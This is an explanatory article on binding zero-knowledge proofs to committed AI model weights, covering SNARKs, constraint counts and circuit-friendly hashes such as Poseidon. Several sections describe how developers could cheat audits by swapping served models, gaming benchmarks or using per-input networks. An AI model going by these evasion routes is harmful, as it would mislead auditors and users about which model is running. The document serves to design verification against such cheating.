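# Circuit-friendly hashes and zero-knowledge audits of AI models: what it costs to bind a proof to a model's weights

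## What is a commitment to model weights, and why would an audit need a proof about it?

A trained AI model consists of an architecture, which specifies a sequence of calculations, and weights, the millions or billions of numbers that those calculations use and that training has adjusted. Many commercial developers keep the weights secret. A *commitment* to model weights is a short value that a developer publishes to fix those numbers without revealing them. With a *zero-knowledge proof* about the commitment, the developer can show an outsider that the committed model has some property, such as a low error rate on the outsider's test questions, while keeping the weights private.

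A developer can pass an evaluation with one model and serve another. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a "Volkswagen scenario", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. A vendor fine-tunes a model for safety, which makes it perform somewhat worse. The vendor reports the safety results, then serves the version without the fine-tuning. The swap takes no skill, because the vendor only has to point the service at a similar model on the same servers, and the replies still look plausible. The motive may simply be to save money, since smaller models cost less to run.

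*FairProof* (2024) addresses one variant, "model swapping", in which an organisation uses different models for different customers and so treats them unequally. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds a routing service that quietly substitutes a cheaper model, and an attacker who tampers with the reply before it reaches the user. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator also cannot confirm that the model it tested is the model now being served.

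An auditor can learn only a limited amount by testing a service from outside. Good replies are weak evidence of which model produced them, and some consequential models, such as those that screen job applications, have no public interface to test. Access to the weights would help a great deal, but developers treat them as trade secrets. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) starts from this conflict between business secrecy and the public's interest in checking models.

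### Fixing the weights without showing them

A *hash function* takes a file of any length and returns a short value of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits, so it reduces a model with seven billion 16-bit weights, a 14-gigabyte file, to 32 bytes. There are more possible files than 32-byte values, so many files must share a value. A hash function is *collision-resistant* if nobody can feasibly find two files that do. For a good 256-bit hash, the best general search method needs about 2^128 attempts, far too many to carry out.

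In a commitment scheme, the developer commits to the weights W by computing c = Com(ck, W; r), in the notation of *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Secure and Private Machine Learning* (Fiore, 2024). Here ck is a public parameter and r is a random value that the developer draws and keeps. The scheme is *binding* if nobody can feasibly find two openings, (W, r) and (W′, r′), that give the same c for different weights. It is *hiding* if commitments to W and to W′ look alike to anyone who does not have r.

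A plain hash of the weights is binding, and this follows directly from collision resistance. It is not hiding, because the same file always gives the same value. Suppose a start-up advertises a model of its own and publishes the plain hash. A competitor who suspects that the model is an unmodified open-weight release can hash the public file and compare. Two equal hashes a year apart would also give away that the start-up had changed nothing. Mixing 256 random bits into the input defeats both tests, since anyone with a guess about the weights would have to guess r as well. (Strictly, collision resistance is not enough for this. A function could resist collisions and still copy part of its input into its output, so designers also assume that the hash behaves like a random function.)

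The leak is serious only when there are only a few candidate sets of weights, because nobody is going to guess billions of freshly trained weights. South and colleagues write their published value simply as H(W), the hash of the weights.

Weights alone do not determine what a model does, so a careful scheme must also fix everything else that does. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) hashes the compiled form of the calculation together with the calibrated weights and any tables the calculation uses. Under this scheme, even recompiling the model invalidates all earlier proofs.

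### The audit in four steps

Ordinarily, the committer opens a commitment by revealing the data and r, and the other side recomputes c. A developer who wants to keep the weights secret cannot do that. But without an opening, the auditor holds 32 bytes that could be a commitment to anything, including a file of random noise, so the audit needs a proof.

1. **Commit.** The developer computes c = Com(W; r) for its weights and publishes c.
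2. **Receive the question.** The auditor sends test inputs S.
3. **Prove the answer.** The developer runs the committed model on S, reports the score v, and makes a proof of this statement: "I know W and r such that c is the commitment to W, and the model with weights W scores v on S."
4. **Verify.** The auditor checks the proof against c, S and v, all of which it has, and accepts or rejects.

The developer has to commit to a model before it sees the audit questions, because otherwise it could tune a model to them and commit to that one. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore have the auditor first set the scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores. The developer then commits, and the auditor chooses the test sequences after that. South and colleagues work with benchmarks that the developer may already know, and they concede that a provider could train a model to game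 a benchmark and then serve that same model faithfully. Such a model would pass every check. Committing first prevents a developer from tailoring a model to the particular questions, but the developer can still train on the kind of question that auditors usually ask.

The commitment is also useful once the model is in use. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) makes explicit that a certificate from an audit doesn't constrain which model the provider runs the next day. The provider therefore also has to prove things about individual answers. In the scheme of South and colleagues, the user receives an answer with a proof and the weight hash, and compares that hash with the one from the published evaluation. The provider can also supply the proof after the answer, or only when a user challenges an answer. A late proof is slightly weaker because it shows that the committed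 model can produce the answer, but not that it did so at the time.

### Witnesses, SNARKs and finite fields

The statement in step 3 has a standard form. ZKProof (2018), a community effort to standardise this branch of cryptography, describes a *relation* as a set of pairs (x, w), where x is the *instance* and w is the *witness*. The verifier sees x, while w stays with the prover. In the audit of Liang and colleagues, the instance contains the architecture, the scoring rule, the test sequences, the commitment and the claimed score. The witness contains the weights and the activations, the intermediate values that each layer of the network passes to the next.

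A *SNARK*, or succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, is a proof for such a relation. It is succinct because its size grows much more slowly than the calculation it covers, and non-interactive because the prover sends a single message, which any third party can check later. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) list the remaining requirements in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. Honest proofs must verify, a prover with realistic computing power must be unable to prove false results, and a zero-knowledge SNARK must reveal nothing about the private inputs beyond what follows from the public ones.

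The audit depends on a SNARK being an argument *of knowledge*. An astronomical number of weight files share each 32-byte hash, so the claim that *some* file with this hash scores well is almost certainly true, whatever model the developer has, and a proof of it would be worthless. A SNARK establishes that the prover actually has a file that has this hash and scores well. Since the commitment is binding, the only file with this hash that the developer can feasibly have is the one it committed to. Fiore summarizes this in two equations, in which integrity comes from the soundness of the proof plus binding, and privacy comes from zero knowledge plus hiding.

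Proof systems of this kind do their arithmetic in a *finite field*, a finite set of numbers where you can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. The usual example is the whole numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 103, 60 + 50 is 7, and one half is 52, because 2 × 52 = 104, which leaves 1. Kang and colleagues use a 254-bit prime. Neural networks normally run on floating-point numbers, but a field has no rounding or decimal point, so imitating floating-point arithmetic in it takes a lot of computation. Developers therefore *quantize* the model first, replacing its numbers with low-precision integers. Kang and colleagues store each weight as an 8-bit integer q and recover the real value as (q − z) × s, with an offset z and a scale s that a whole layer often shares. As *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* acknowledges, the proof therefore concerns the quantized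 model, not the floating-point original.

Next the developer must express the calculation as a *circuit*, a network of additions and multiplications with no loops, and then translate it into a list of equations over the field, called *constraints*. This translation is called *arithmetization*. The witness is a set of values that satisfies all the constraints. The rest of the proof system encodes these values as polynomials and tests the equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so in a field with about 2^254 elements, a single random test almost always detects a false equation. To keep the prover from changing the polynomials after seeing the test point, many systems use a *polynomial commitment*, which fixes a polynomial and later lets the prover prove its value at a chosen point.

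### A fifth power and an XOR

The prover's time and memory depend largely on the number of constraints, which can bear little relation to how hard a calculation is for an ordinary computer. In the *R1CS* (rank-one constraint system) format, each constraint multiplies two linear combinations of variables and sets the product equal to a third, so additions need no constraints of their own. RareSkills' *Converting Algebraic Circuits to R1CS (Rank One Constraint System)* attributes the limit of one multiplication per constraint to bilinear pairings, an operation on elliptic curves whose output cannot go through the same operation again.

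To prove that y = x^5, the prover uses two helper variables, a and b, and three constraints. The last column gives the values for x = 3, modulo 103.

| Constraint | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| x · x = a | a is x² | 3 · 3 = 9 |
| a · a = b | b is x⁴ | 9 · 9 = 81 |
| b · x = y | y is x⁵ | 81 · 3 = 243, which is 37 |

A prover who set a to 10 would violate the first line. Additions need no constraints of their own, so the fifth power of a long sum such as 3x + 7z + 12 also takes three constraints.

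Now take the XOR of two 32-bit numbers, which compares them bit by bit and returns 1 wherever they differ. The XOR of 6 and 3 (110 and 011 in binary) is 5 (101). A processor does this in one instruction. A field has no notion of bits, so the prover must supply the bits of each number as extra variables and prove that they are right:

- Each bit u needs the constraint u · (u − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. That makes 32 constraints per number.
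- One more constraint per number checks that the bits, multiplied by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, add up to it.
- Each pair of bits u and v then needs one constraint for the result t, namely 2u · v = u + v − t.

The total is 33 + 33 + 32 = 98 constraints, or 99 if the next step needs the result as a single number. *circuits constraint by constraint*, a walkthrough of the cryptocurrency Zcash's circuits, has the same pattern for a 64-bit value, with 64 constraints for the bits and one for packing them together. The developer cannot save constraints by leaving out the bit checks, because the equation above computes XOR only when its inputs are bits. With u = 2 and v = 1, it gives t = −1, which is not a bit. *R1CS Verification with Axe*, which describes a tool for verifying such circuits, notes that the tool cannot resolve an XOR constraint until it has shown that the inputs are single bits.

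Once the prover has split a number into bits, it can reuse them, so each XOR in a long chain needs closer to 32 constraints than 98. That is still ten times as many as a fifth power needs in a 254-bit field, even though a processor does far more work to compute the fifth power than the XOR. SHA-256 consists largely of bit operations on 32-bit words. Poseidon, a hash function designed for circuits, instead relies on field additions, multiplications and small powers such as x^5.

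### The same checks in a table

*Plonk-style* systems, among them the Halo2 system that Kang and colleagues use, lay the values out in a table and check each row against a fixed set of equations, called gates. A multiplication gate over columns a, b and c reads

q · (a · b − c) = 0,

where q is a further column, the *selector*, that holds 1 in rows where the gate should apply and 0 elsewhere. With this gate alone, x^5 fills three rows: (x, x, x²), (x², x², x⁴) and (x⁴, x, x⁵). The table also needs *copy constraints*, which force two cells to hold the same value. Without them the x² in the first row and the x² in the second would be unrelated numbers.

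So far this is R1CS in another layout, but here the designer can choose more complex gates. Findora, a blockchain project, uses a gate whose equation contains four fifth-power terms as well as ordinary products and sums, so a single row can hold what would take twelve constraints in R1CS. Plonk-style systems also allow *lookups*, which check that a group of cells matches some row of a fixed table. With a table of all 65,536 pairs of bytes and their XORs, a 32-bit XOR takes only four lookups and a few sums, and the lookups also confirm that each piece is a byte. The table is far too large to be worth using for a single XOR, but over a million XORs it saves many times more work than it adds.

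Neural networks suit this format fairly well. Kang and colleagues use a gate for dot products, which make up most of the computation. For activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between layers, they look up the results in a precomputed table.

So raw counts in the two formats are not comparable. A hash that takes 240 constraints in R1CS and 60 rows in a Plonk-style table does not necessarily take a quarter of the work to prove in the table. Findora's rows have five columns of values and twelve selectors, and higher-degree equations add work for the prover on every row. Kang and colleagues say that the work of proving in Halo2 is complex to model precisely, and that it generally rises with the number of rows, columns, gates, copy constraints and lookups. Counts are good for comparing two hashes within one format, on the same system. Comparing across formats requires measured proving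 times, which depend on the hardware. Counts are even less useful for systems such as that of Liang and colleagues, which prove matrix products with the *sumcheck protocol*, a method for checking a very large sum through a short series of random tests.

### Who might cheat

An audit has to allow for a dishonest developer. South and colleagues consider a developer that might claim performance none of its models reaches, or swap the model behind the service. Liang and colleagues list more specific ways to cheat. Their dishonest trainer may use weights other than the committed ones, alter the architecture or the scoring rule, adapt the weights after seeing the questions, or report a score that the committed weights do not attain. The protocol must defeat all of these without assuming anything about how the developer trained the model.

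Liang and colleagues trust the auditor to follow the procedure and report the verdict truthfully, but assume that it may try to work out the weights, activations or training data from everything it receives. Zero knowledge protects the developer against this only partly. The architecture is public in their protocol, and the proofs of South and colleagues implicitly leak its general form. If the developer also publishes the model's output on every test question, a rival can train an imitation on those outputs. To avoid this, South and colleagues suggest a further proof that reveals only the final accuracy figure, though this takes extra computation.

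Some proof systems need public parameters that somebody generates once from secret randomness, and anyone who kept that secret could forge proofs. South and colleagues take theirs from a public ceremony with many contributors, which is safe as long as at least one contributor destroyed their share of the secret. An auditor should not accept parameters that the developer made alone.

### Two costs

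The statement in step 3 combines two claims, which *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) writes as separate conditions: the instance and the witness satisfy the relation, and the witness matches the earlier commitment. *Computation cost* is the work of proving that the network, with some set of weights, produces the score v on the inputs S. *Commitment cost* is the work of proving that those weights match the commitment c.

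The proof must also show that the committed weights are the ones used in the calculation. *VRMaaS* (2026), a framework for proving the outputs of reward models (models that grade other models' answers during training), checks a weight against the commitment and also checks that the calculation used the same weight. Without the second check, a developer could prove a calculation with one model's weights and attach the proof to another model's commitment.

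Liang and colleagues commit to the weights once for each saved version of the model and reuse the result, but every audit needs new commitments to the activations. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic's FlashProve prototype takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model with 400 billion weights, then makes a separate proof for each request. A reported "cost of the commitment" may therefore mean the computation needed to make c, or the computation needed in every proof to show that the weights match it.

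Hash functions cause trouble in the recurring part. The most direct way to show the match is to compute the hash of the private weights inside the circuit and require the result to equal the published value, as Kang and colleagues do. Lycklama and colleagues grant that this method is simple and general, but say that it comes to account for most of the prover's work as the committed data grows. Proving the model's computation takes more work when the auditor asks more or longer questions, but the work of recomputing the hash depends on the size of the model, however little the auditor asks. For a model with a billion weights, a proof about one yes-or-no answer requires hashing all billion of them.

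## How do circuit-friendly hashes reduce the number of constraints?

Recomputing a hash inside a proof requires constraints for every operation in the hash. SHA-256 takes nearly 28,000 constraints for each 64 bytes of input. Poseidon takes 243 for almost the same amount of input because it consists of field operations.

### Where SHA-256's constraints go

SHA-256 processes its input in 512-bit blocks. A *compression function* mixes each block into a running state of eight 32-bit words. It expands the block's 16 words into a schedule of 64 words, then runs 64 rounds, each of which recomputes two of the eight state words and shifts the others along. It uses only bitwise logic such as XOR and AND, rotations, shifts, and additions that drop any carry beyond the 32nd bit.

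An MIT thesis, *On Deploying Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, works out the price of each operation in a circuit where every bit of the state is a separate variable:

- A rotation or shift by a fixed amount is free, since the circuit just reads the same variables in a different order.
- The XOR of three words takes two constraints per bit, or 64.
- The "choice" function, which uses one word to select bits from two others, takes one per bit, or 32. The "majority" function takes two per bit, or 64.
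- An addition of two words takes 34. The field gets the sum right at once, but the sum may have 33 bits, and the next XOR will need them separately. That takes 33 bit checks and one constraint to tie the bits to the sum.

One round contains two three-way XORs, a majority and a choice, which take 224 constraints, and the additions bring the total to 306, or 19,584 over 64 rounds. The schedule adds 8,032 and the last step 288, so the whole function takes 27,904. Hopwood (2018), in notes for a Zcash workshop, gives about 27,534, so people who optimise the circuit by hand seem to reach about the same size. The hand-made version in the thesis took two PhD students a week, but automatic tools produce much larger circuits. A circuit compiler given an ordinary C program for the same function produced 58,160 gates, and a circuit that simulates a whole processor would have needed more than 5.7 million.

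Hopwood also compares operations on a processor with the same operations in a circuit. On a processor, an AND takes less than a ten-thousandth of the time of a field multiplication, but in a circuit each takes one constraint. Division takes about as long as a hundred multiplications on a processor, but only one multiplication in a circuit, because the prover can supply the quotient q and show that q · b = a. A hash designed for circuits should therefore avoid operations on bits and use few multiplications, but it can use any number of additions.

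### Poseidon's sponge

The Poseidon hash (Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues, 2021) follows this approach. Its state consists of t field elements, most commonly three of about 255 bits each. The hash is a *sponge*, which alternates between adding input to the state and scrambling the state with a fixed permutation. The part of the state that receives input is the *rate*, and the rest is the *capacity*. With t = 3, the rate is two elements and the capacity is one.

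To hash a message, the developer sets the capacity element to a constant, adds the first two message elements to the rate, and applies the permutation. The developer repeats the addition and permutation for each remaining pair of elements. The hash is one element of the final rate. A five-element message needs a 1 as padding to make three pairs, so hashing it takes three permutations.

The capacity element protects against attackers who run the permutation backwards, which anyone can do. If the message could be added to the whole state, an attacker could choose a final state and work back to many different messages. Because the message is never added directly to the capacity element, the attacker can match the required capacity value only by chance. A capacity of c bits gives about c/2 bits of security against collisions, so a single 255-bit element is enough for the usual 128-bit level.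 The capacity element's starting constant also separates different uses of the hash. Grassi and colleagues propose 3 for a node in a full binary tree and 2^64 for a message of variable length with a one-element hash, which keeps a tree node from hashing to the same value as an ordinary two-element message.

### One round of the permutation

Each round of the permutation has three steps.

1. **Add constants.** Each element gets its own fixed constant, different in every round. Without the constants, a state of zeros would stay zeros for ever.
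2. **Apply the S-box.** An *S-box* is a small non-linear function. Poseidon's is a power, usually x^5.
3. **Mix.** A fixed t × t matrix multiplies the state, so that each new element is a weighted sum of all the old ones.

Designers use x^5 instead of x^3, which takes fewer multiplications, because the S-box has to be reversible and cubing is not reversible in many fields. Modulo 103, for example, the cubes of 1, 46 and 56 are all 1, whereas no two numbers have the same fifth power. Cubing is also irreversible, and the fifth power reversible, in the scalar fields of BLS12-381 and BN254, two elliptic curves that many SNARKs use. For a field of prime size p, designers choose the smallest exponent above 1 that shares no factor with p − 1.

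*Full* rounds apply the S-box to every element of the state, while *partial* rounds apply it to only one. In an example with t = 3 and arithmetic modulo 103, the state is (3, 1, 2) after the round adds its constants. The mixing matrix in this example replaces each element with the sum of the whole state plus that element.

| Step | Full round | Partial round |
|---|---|---|
| After the constants | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
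| After the S-box | 37, 1, 32 | 37, 1, 2 |
| After mixing | 4, 71, 102 | 77, 41, 42 |

In the full round, for example, the three values after the S-box add up to 70, and 70 + 37 = 107, which is 4 modulo 103. Even in the partial round, the single fifth power has affected all three elements by the end.

Poseidon's actual matrices must be *MDS* (maximum distance separable), meaning that every square submatrix is invertible. A change to one input element therefore changes every output element, and a change to two inputs leaves at most one output unchanged. The MDS property alone is not quite enough, because an earlier version of Poseidon allowed some MDS matrices under which differences between certain inputs could pass through many partial rounds without ever reaching an S-box. The designers now test each matrix for this before using it. They also generate the constants and matrices with a public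 procedure, because anyone free to choose them might be able to plant a weakness.

### Why most rounds are partial

The permutation has four full rounds, then many partial rounds, then four more full rounds. This layout comes from the HADES design strategy.

The two kinds of round protect against different attacks. In a statistical attack, the attacker follows how a small difference in the input spreads through the rounds. Full rounds are good at stopping this because the difference has to pass through many S-boxes, and Grassi and colleagues find that six full rounds are enough for their main versions. In an algebraic attack, the attacker writes the whole function as polynomial equations and tries to solve them. The defence is to make the degree of those polynomials very high, and a round with one S-box raises the degree nearly as much as a round with three. Every round multiplies the degree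 by up to 5, so after 65 rounds it can reach 5^65, or about 2^151.

The designers calculated how many rounds the known attacks could break, then added a margin of two full rounds and 7.5% more partial rounds. They call the size of this margin arbitrary. For 128-bit security with t = 3, this gave 8 full and 57 partial rounds.

### Counting to 243

In R1CS, only the S-boxes need constraints, because the constants and the matrix produce only weighted sums. In a partial round, the two elements that skip the S-box need no new variables, because the prover carries them into the next round as sums of earlier variables. These sums grow to as many as 59 earlier values by the last partial round, but this adds little to the prover's work.

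The count for t = 3 is therefore short:

- The 8 full rounds have 3 S-boxes each, which makes 24.
- The 57 partial rounds have 1 each, which makes 57.
- The total is 81 S-boxes at three constraints each, or **243 constraints**.

Poseidon would need 585 constraints if all 65 of its rounds were full. SHA-256's compression function takes in almost the same amount of data but needs about 115 times as many constraints as Poseidon actually does.

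An actual implementation can have somewhat more constraints. Grassi and colleagues measured one in libsnark, a widely used SNARK library, that had 276. On a desktop computer, proving one hash took 43 milliseconds and verifying the proof took about a millisecond.

A wider state needs fewer constraints per element hashed, because the number of partial rounds hardly grows with the width t. All three versions below have 8 full rounds.

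| State size t | Message elements per call | Partial rounds | S-boxes | Constraints | Constraints per message element |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 57 | 81 | 243 | 121.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 60 | 100 | 300 | 75 |
| 9 | 8 | 63 | 135 | 405 | about 51 |

Multiplying by a t × t matrix takes up to t² multiplications, one for each entry. These add no constraints in R1CS, but they take time on an ordinary processor and add work in some other proof systems.

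### Other ways to spend few multiplications

Poseidon was not the first circuit-friendly hash, and it does not use the fewest constraints. The table gives the number of R1CS constraints needed to hash two field elements, or 512 bits for SHA-256 and BLAKE2s.

| Hash | Non-linear part | Constraints | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | Bit operations | about 27,534 | Hopwood |
| BLAKE2s | Bit operations | 21,136 | Hopwood |
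| Pedersen hash | Elliptic-curve additions | 1,369 | Hopwood |
| MiMC | One cube per round, 324 rounds | 648 | Grassi and colleagues |
| Rescue | Fifth powers and fifth roots of every element, 16 rounds | 288 | Grassi and colleagues |
| Poseidon | Fifth powers, mostly of one element | 243 | Grassi and colleagues |
| Anemoi | Paired elements | about half of Poseidon's | *New Design Techniques for Efficient Arithmetization-Oriented Hash Functions* |

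**MiMC**, the simplest of these hashes, splits its state into two halves. Each round cubes a value computed from one half and adds the result to the other. The round is reversible even in fields where cubing is not, so MiMC can use cubes, which take only two constraints each, in any field. But with only one cube per round, the degree grows slowly, so the hash needs hundreds of rounds.

**Rescue** relies on the fact that a circuit can check a result without computing it. For example, the fifth root of 37 modulo 103 is 3. Computing that root means raising 37 to the 41st power, but to check it, the prover supplies the 3 and shows that 3^5 = 37, which takes the same three constraints as any fifth power. A root therefore has a very high degree but needs few constraints. Rescue alternates powers and roots across the whole state, and needs only 16 rounds where Poseidon needs 65. Whoever computes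 the hash still has to find the roots outside the circuit, and each one takes hundreds of multiplications in a 255-bit field. In the benchmarks of Grassi and colleagues, one Rescue permutation took 0.525 milliseconds and one Poseidon permutation took 0.033. **Rescue-Prime** is a later revision of Rescue.

**Griffin** uses fewer roots. Each round raises one element to a power, takes a root of another, and multiplies each remaining element by a quadratic function of the others. With three elements and fifth powers, these steps take 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 constraints per round, and about a dozen rounds are enough.

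**Anemoi** generalises Rescue's trick. A root and a power are the same relation between two numbers, with input and output swapped. Anemoi allows any linear mixing of inputs and outputs, not only a swap, and uses a function that is complicated to compute but satisfies a simple equation after such a mixing. (This relationship is called CCZ-equivalence.) The paper reports half the number of R1CS constraints and two to three times the speed of Rescue-Prime outside a circuit. It also proposes Jive, a compression mode for trees that adds the permutation's input to its output and so needs no capacity element.

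**Poseidon2** keeps the same S-boxes but uses simpler matrices that need up to 90% fewer multiplications. This doesn't reduce the number of constraints in R1CS. A version with t = 4, 8 full rounds and 56 partial rounds has 88 S-boxes and 264 constraints, whichever matrices it uses. The inner matrix is no longer MDS, and according to *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (Khovratovich, 2026), this has since reduced Poseidon2's security margin.

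**Reinforced Concrete**, **Tip5** and **Monolith** rely on lookups. They split a field element into small pieces, replace each piece with an entry from a fixed table, and recombine the results. This operation is a polynomial of very high degree over the field, so a few rounds are enough, and it runs quickly on a processor. R1CS has no lookups, so splitting elements into pieces there would add many constraints, as it does for SHA-256. Kudelski Security's *Implementing ZK-focused hash schemes* therefore treats Reinforced Concrete as a design for Plonk and leaves it out of a hash comparison based mostly on R1CS constraint counts.

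### Why the ranking changes with the proof system

Poseidon's count of 243 constraints assumes that additions are free, but in a basic Plonk-style circuit they take up rows. The simplest gate joins two inputs to one output, so a weighted sum of three elements takes two rows. Mixing a three-element state therefore takes six rows per round, or 390 over 65 rounds, in addition to the 243 for the fifth powers. Other circuits also grow when they are converted from R1CS to Plonk. *Plonkify* (Zhu, 2025) presents a tool for this conversion, and a circuit with 229,847 constraints in R1CS had 855,296 in plain Plonk and 429,166 with custom gates.

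Custom gates can recover the loss, because Poseidon repeats almost the same round many times. Grassi and colleagues measure the prover's work in elliptic-curve multiplications, the slowest part of proving in Plonk. They estimate that for t = 3, a round takes 330 multiplications with standard gates and 14 with gates built for Poseidon. The blockchain company Aztec also uses custom gates for Poseidon2. In its *Stdlib Poseidon2 Hash Implementation*, each partial round fills a single row of the proof system's table. But the hash then has to fit the table. Aztec's constants cover only t = 4 because the table's width allows nothing else, according to *On the usability differences between Poseidon and Poseidon2*, a thread on the company's forum.

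So Poseidon2, which is no better than Poseidon in R1CS, can save up to 70% of the constraints in Plonk. Anemoi's advantage shrinks instead. It needs about half as many constraints as Poseidon in R1CS, but its designers claim a reduction of only 21 to 35% in Plonk against a highly optimised Poseidon. (An earlier talk, Bouvier (2022), in *Anemoi and Jive*, advertised up to 54%, with 51 constraints against 110. The later range is probably the safer guide.)

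Lookups also narrow the gap between SHA-256 and the newer hashes. Zcash's *16-bit table chip for SHA-256* describes a circuit with a table of all 65,536 16-bit numbers, each next to a "spread" form with a zero inserted before every bit. For example, the numbers 6, 3 and 1 are 110, 011 and 001 in binary, and their spread forms are 010100, 000101 and 000001. Adding the spread forms with ordinary field addition gives 011010, which splits into the pairs 01, 10 and 10. Each pair counts how many of the three numbers have a 1 in that position. The right-hand bits of the pairs, 100, are the XOR of the three numbers, and the left-hand bits, 011, are their majority. The circuit therefore uses one addition and a few lookups instead of a separate constraint for every bit.

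In STARKs, a family of proof systems that need no trusted setup, the prover's work grows roughly with the number of columns, the number of steps and the degree of the equations, while the number of equations has little effect. Replacing a cube with a fifth power in the S-box raises the degree from three to five, so the prover's estimated work rises by two thirds. In R1CS, the same change raises the number of constraints per S-box by half, from two to three.

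The number of constraints also depends on the field, and many STARKs use much smaller fields. A single 31-bit element is far too short to serve as the capacity, so the state needs many more elements. Khovratovich lists versions of Poseidon with 16 elements over KoalaBear, a 31-bit prime, and with 8 elements over Goldilocks, a 64-bit prime. KoalaBear permits cubes, which take two multiplications, whereas Goldilocks requires x^7, which takes four. A general mixing matrix has 256 entries for 16 elements, compared with 9 for three elements, so simpler matrices matter much more in these fields. Tip5 and Monolith also target small primes, where splitting an element into bytes yields only a few pieces.

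For an R1CS system over a 255-bit field, Griffin and Anemoi need the fewest constraints, while Poseidon and Rescue-Prime need noticeably more. Poseidon2 or Anemoi suits a Plonk-style system with suitable custom gates. Reinforced Concrete suits one with efficient lookups, as do Tip5 and Monolith if the field is small. A developer who changes proof systems may therefore have to change hashes too. Ivezic (2026), in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*, reports that the cryptographer Ron Rothblum objects to circuit-friendly hashes partly because each is efficient only over the field it was designed for. SHA-256 stays the same whatever the proof system, and newer binary-field systems prove it efficiently.

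### Proving membership in a tree

*Merkle trees* motivated most of this work. A Merkle tree is built by hashing the items of a long list in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the *root*, remains. To show that an item is on the list, a prover recomputes the path from the item to the root, which requires only the item and one neighbouring hash per level. In private cryptocurrencies, users do this in zero knowledge to prove that a coin is in the tree without revealing which one. In an early version of Zcash, which used SHA-256, making a proof took 42 seconds.

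A tree with 32 levels can hold about 4.3 billion items. A path through it takes 32 hashes of two elements each, which with Poseidon requires about 32 × 243 = 7,776 constraints. At each level the circuit also has to put the two hashes in the right order without revealing which is on the left, which adds two constraints, or 64 in all. With SHA-256, the hashes alone would take 32 × 27,904 = 892,928 constraints.

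Wider trees need even fewer constraints. If each node has four children, the same number of items needs 16 levels at 300 constraints each, or 4,800 in total. With eight children, it needs 11 levels at 405 each, or 4,455, which is only 345 fewer. *On Efficient and Secure Compression Modes for Arithmetization-Oriented Hashing* combines wider trees with a compression mode designed for fixed-length inputs, and reports proofs up to 2.5 times faster than with Poseidon in a binary tree.

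Measured times follow the constraint counts fairly well. For a tree with 30 levels and the Bulletproofs proof system, Grassi and colleagues report that making a proof takes 8.4 seconds with Poseidon on their fastest curve, compared with 582 seconds for SHA-256, a figure they take from the original Bulletproofs paper. Poseidon is therefore about 70 times faster with about 100 times fewer constraints, although the two measurements may come from different machines. The abstract of *Poseidon* describes such a proof as possible "in less than a second", which fits the reported time for verifying a proof rather than making one.

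The other uses Grassi and colleagues suggest also involve small amounts of data: commitments to a few values, records with several fields, and encryption that a third party can check. For commitments, they recommend a single call with a state of two to five elements. Filecoin's *Poseidon Spec*, written for a data-storage network that relies heavily on Merkle trees, defines the hash for inputs of 2, 4, 8 and 11 field elements. The longest of these inputs is about 350 bytes, while a model's weights take up gigabytes.

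## How have published audit systems tied their proofs to a hash of the weights?

Early proofs about neural networks covered small image classifiers, trained on handwritten digits or thumbnail photographs. In October 2022, Kang and colleagues proved predictions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million weights, on ImageNet, a standard collection of full-size photographs. Some earlier protocols already had the server commit to its model by other means. Kang and colleagues instead took an existing circuit for Poseidon, hashed the hidden data inside the proof, and made the result public. They describe three settings:

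- **Hidden input, public weights.** The proof reveals a hash of the input. This suits a search through private documents. One side in a lawsuit hashes its documents in advance, the other side sends a classifier, and the first side proves which documents the classifier picks out.
- **Public input, hidden weights.** The proof reveals a hash of the weights. An auditor who supplies the test questions needs this setting.
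- **Both hidden.** The proof reveals both hashes.

Each test image gets its own proof, so without a hash of the weights, a provider could use a different network for each image. It could classify a picture of a cat with a network that always answers "cat", and a picture of a dog with one that always answers "dog". In a test of 600 images, all 600 proofs would be valid and the accuracy would be 100%. If every proof also has to produce the same published hash, the provider has to use one set of weights throughout.

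### An accuracy check with money at stake

Kang and colleagues designed their accuracy check for a buyer who wants to know how good a model is before paying for it. The protocol assumes that obtaining a labelled example costs more than proving a prediction, which in turn costs more than running the model once.

1. The provider publishes the hash of its weights, along with the proof system's keys, which fix the architecture. The buyer publishes a hash of the test set.
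2. Each side puts 2NE and a small fee into escrow.
3. The buyer sends the test set. The provider can run its model on the examples and withdraw if the score is too low, in which case the buyer pays NP for the run.
4. If the provider continues, it sends the model's outputs with a proof for each.
5. The buyer works out the accuracy. If it meets the agreed target, the buyer pays 2NZ. If not, the provider forfeits 2NE to the buyer.

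Because the buyer also commits in step 1, it can't switch to harder questions later. The right to withdraw protects an honest provider from a buyer with a badly labelled test set, but a provider with a poor model could also use it to keep trying until it got an easy test. Providers therefore must lock up a large deposit for each model, and buyers are supposed to avoid any provider that fails more than 1% of its checks. To hide one failure, a provider would have to stage 99 sham checks, and the escrow fees are set so that this isn't profitable.

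The escrow only gives both sides a reason to take part. The proofs and hashes make the accuracy figure trustworthy, and a regulator that could compel a developer to answer would not need the escrow.

The number of test images follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For N randomly drawn images, the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2Nε²). Setting this to 5% gives N = ln 20 / (2ε²), which is 600 images for a margin of five percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The table gives the original prices and the lower ones Kang and colleagues reported in a version submitted to the ICLR 2024 conference.

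| Margin | Test images | Cost, 2022 | Cost, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 600 | $99.93 | $63.71 |
| 2.5 points | 2,396 | $399.08 | $254.40 |
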